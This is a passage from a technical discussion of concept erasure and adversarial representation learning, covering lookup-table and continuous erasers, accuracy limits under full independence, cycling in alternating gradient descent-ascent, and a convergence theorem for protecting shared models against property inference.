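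The paper's proof that a defender can reach the ceiling assumes that the set of possible vectors is finite, that no vector occurs in more than one group, and that the groups' probabilities are the same up to reordering. For instance, if 70% of women have the vector $x_1$, then 70% of men must have some other vector. The defender can then match vectors of equal probability.

According to the paper, a defender can't reach the ceiling when the groups' probabilities differ. This is true only if each vector always gets the same replacement. Suppose women split 70–30 between their two vectors and men split 50–50. The defender can add a third output and choose some replacements at random:

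| Original vector | Group | Share of group | Replacement (share of group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Women | 70% | $r_1$ (50%) or $r_2$ (20%) |
| $x_2$ | Women | 30% | $r_3$ (30%) |
| $x_3$ | Men | 50% | $r_1$ (50%) |
| $x_4$ | Men | 50% | $r_2$ (20%) or $r_3$ (30%) |

Both groups now produce the three outputs in the same proportions, so gender can't be inferred from the output. Anyone who knows the gender can still work out the original vector from the output, so the output retains the full 0.94 bits that the ceiling allows. The paper's own method usually changes the vectors so that every group has the distribution of one of the groups, which would retain at most 0.70 bits here.

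The method needs a finite set of vectors because it is essentially a lookup table, with an entry and a probability for each one. The paper argues that this suits word vectors, since English has finitely many words. Vectors computed from sentences vary continuously, so any exact vector has probability zero and the table has no entry for a new one. In tests on gender in GloVe vectors and religion in text vectors from OpenAI, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples. Their method leaked much less than earlier ones, but they suspect that the estimates made it lose some of the other information.

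A lookup table can also match vectors in useless ways. If a collection has as many women as men, and its biographies are all different and equally likely, any pairing of women with men reaches the ceiling. The table could give a nurse and a surgeon the same erased vector, and only someone who had the table and knew the person's gender could tell which of the two it stood for.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the result to continuous vectors. It replaces the table with a smooth, invertible map for each group, and all the maps lead to the same distribution. To avoid arbitrary pairings, the method mostly matches vectors that differ by the shift between the group averages.

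The defender has to know which map to apply to a new vector, so the theory assumes a classifier that always identifies the group correctly. Real groups overlap, so no classifier can be perfect. Each round of Saillenfest's algorithm rotates all the vectors and reshapes every coordinate towards a bell curve, separately for each predicted group. With perfect predictions, the rounds provably bring all groups to the same distribution. Each wrong prediction applies the wrong map to a vector, and Saillenfest shows that these errors reduce the progress of every round and rule out exact convergence.

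### What independence costs in accuracy

Full independence also limits how accurately anyone can predict a related task label from the erased vector alone. Suppose a task label $Y$ and the concept $Z$ are each 1 for half of all people, and they agree for 90% of people. Then $Y$ is 1 for 90% of one group and 10% of the other, as in the lipstick example for the celebrity photographs. By the same arithmetic, any prediction that is independent of $Z$ is wrong at least $(0.9-0.1)/2$, or 40%, of the time. Accuracy is therefore at most 60%, regardless of how good the eraser is or how much data the defender has. If $Y$ and $Z$ agree only 60% of the time, the minimum error falls to $(0.6-0.4)/2$, or 10%, and if they are unrelated, it is zero.

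*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that whenever predictions are independent of group membership, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group with $Y=1$). *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference.

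In the most skewed tweets used to test INLP, race and sentiment agreed 80% of the time. Completely erasing race would cap sentiment accuracy at 70% on data with that skew. A classifier reached 76% when race and sentiment were unrelated, so that would be too high a target for a complete eraser.

The eraser that retains the most information may not allow the best predictions. Suppose $X$ records only $Y$ and $Z$, which agree 90% of the time. Both groups split 90–10, so the lookup method applies. It merges the two common cases into one value and the two rare cases into another, so the erased vector records only whether $Y$ and $Z$ agree. This vector retains 0.47 bits, the most possible. Together with $Z$ it determines $Y$, but on its own it predicts $Y$ no better than a coin toss.

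Another eraser outputs a guess at $Y$, randomly changing just enough correct guesses that exactly half of each group gets a 1. It retains only 0.11 bits but reaches the 60% limit. A defender therefore has to decide whether the people who use the erased vectors will also know the concept.

### Why taking turns can fail

None of these results shows that training finds the equilibrium, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge about their own guarantees.

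The simplest failure needs two numbers. Let $x$ be the strength and sign with which an encoder writes an attribute into its output, and let $y$ be the weight that the adversary gives to that output. The adversary tries to raise $f(x,y)=xy$ and the encoder tries to lower it. At the equilibrium, $x=y=0$, the attribute is gone. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, then

$$x' = x-\eta y,\qquad y' = y+\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

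With $\eta=0.1$, each step increases the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1%, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}$, or about 1.64. Each step is at a right angle to the line back to the equilibrium, so it ends slightly further out. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that no positive constant step size reverses it.

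If the encoder moves first and the adversary responds to the new $x$, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays exactly the same from round to round. If the players start at $x=1$ and $y=0$ with steps of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium always stays between about 0.98 and 1.03. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that alternating steps in this game remain bounded but never converge. The encoders that fooled their own adversary on the tweets but failed against a new one may have been circling similarly, since $xy$ is negative as often as positive along such a path.

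The average position does converge, and its distance from the equilibrium after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/(\eta t)$. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of $1/T$ for games that are linear in each player's move and have an equilibrium in the interior of the allowed region. If the positions themselves keep circling, such a rate can only describe their averages. In the example, averaging works for the defender because an encoder that alternates between positive and negative $x$ averages zero. Averaging helps less with a network of many layers, where averaging the weights doesn't average what the network computes. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) discusses other gradient methods, some of which do converge on these games and usually do better when the players alternate.

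R-LACE uses plain alternating steps, and Ravfogel and colleagues saw it rotate, with a loss that didn't settle smoothly. They therefore stopped at intervals, froze the current projection, trained a classifier against it until it stopped improving, and measured its accuracy on separate data. In every experiment, the search eventually reached a projection on which this classifier did no better than guessing the majority label, and they kept that projection. The method depends on this test because the last projection isn't guaranteed to be good.

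A stronger adversary can make the defender's path simpler. Suppose $y$ must lie between −1 and 1, and the adversary finds the best $y$ before every encoder step. If $x$ starts at 1, the best $y$ is 1 until $x$ reaches zero, so the encoder moves $x$ straight to zero in ten steps of 0.1.

### A convergence theorem and its limits

*Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for a contest in which the adversary stays close to its best response. In this contest, a bank wants to sell a model that predicts which customers will respond to telemarketing, and a buyer may try to infer from it what share of the customers in the training data had defaulted on loans. The buyer trains many models on data with known default rates and learns how the rate shows in a model's weights or outputs. Each time the bank changes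 its model, the buyer refits the attack, giving the most weight to those of its own models that most resemble the bank's. The defense protects facts about a dataset and doesn't erase anything from activations, but the rounds have the same form.

Let $\theta_t$ be the weights of the bank's model in round $t$, $\phi_t$ those of the attack, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the best attack on a model with weights $\theta$. The defender's loss $L$ adds the model's error on its own task and subtracts the error of that best attack. After $T$ rounds, the theorem states,

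$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\big\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\big\|^2=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right),\qquad E\big\|\phi_T-\phi^*(\theta_T)\big\|^2=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

The defender's average squared gradient shrinks towards zero as the attack approaches its optimum. Progress is slow, since reducing the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds.

The proof assumes that gradients change smoothly, that their random errors are limited, and that the attack's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate. Each defended model therefore has exactly one best attack. The game $xy$ has no such curvature in $y$. If the adversary instead maximizes $xy-\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, its best response is $y=x$, and the spiral turns inwards. With simultaneous steps of 0.1 from $x=1$ and $y=0$, the players' distance from the equilibrium falls below 1% of its starting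 value after 100 steps.

The theorem doesn't cover the attack that Yang and colleagues tested, a neural network with three hidden layers, because the network's loss isn't convex in its weights. The proof also treats each move as a small gradient step that accounts for how the attack will respond, but in the published algorithm the defender fully solves an optimization problem against a fixed attack before the attack changes. The last line of the proof contains the term $2b_t^2$, where $b_t$ limits the systematic error in the defender's gradient, and nothing in the assumptions makes this term shrink. If $b_t$ stayed at 0.1, the bound would level off at 0.02 instead of reaching zero.

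Even where the theorem applies, it leads only to a stationary point, where small changes to the model no longer improve the defender's loss, and this point may not be secure. Suppose a model encodes a secret with strength $x$, the adversary gains $x^2$, and the task loss is $(1-x)^2$ because the task needs some of the same information. The defender minimizes the sum and settles at $x=0.5$. The gradient there is zero, so further rounds change nothing, but the adversary can still read the secret. In more complicated games, a stationary point may not even be the best compromise nearby. The theorem also covers only the type of attack included in the defender's loss.

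The model's security therefore has to be measured. Yang and colleagues measured how often the attack correctly identified whether the default rate was above or below 5%. Its accuracy was 55% with access to the model's weights and 52% with queries alone. When the defense was trained against a non-adaptive attack instead, the accuracies were 60% and 61%. Each figure comes from 100 random splits of the data and has a standard error of about five points, so the 55% result is compatible both with chance and with no improvement over non-adaptive training. When they fully trained all of the adversary's own models instead of approximating most of them, the attack's accuracy fell to 50% in both settings, but the computation took two to four times as long.
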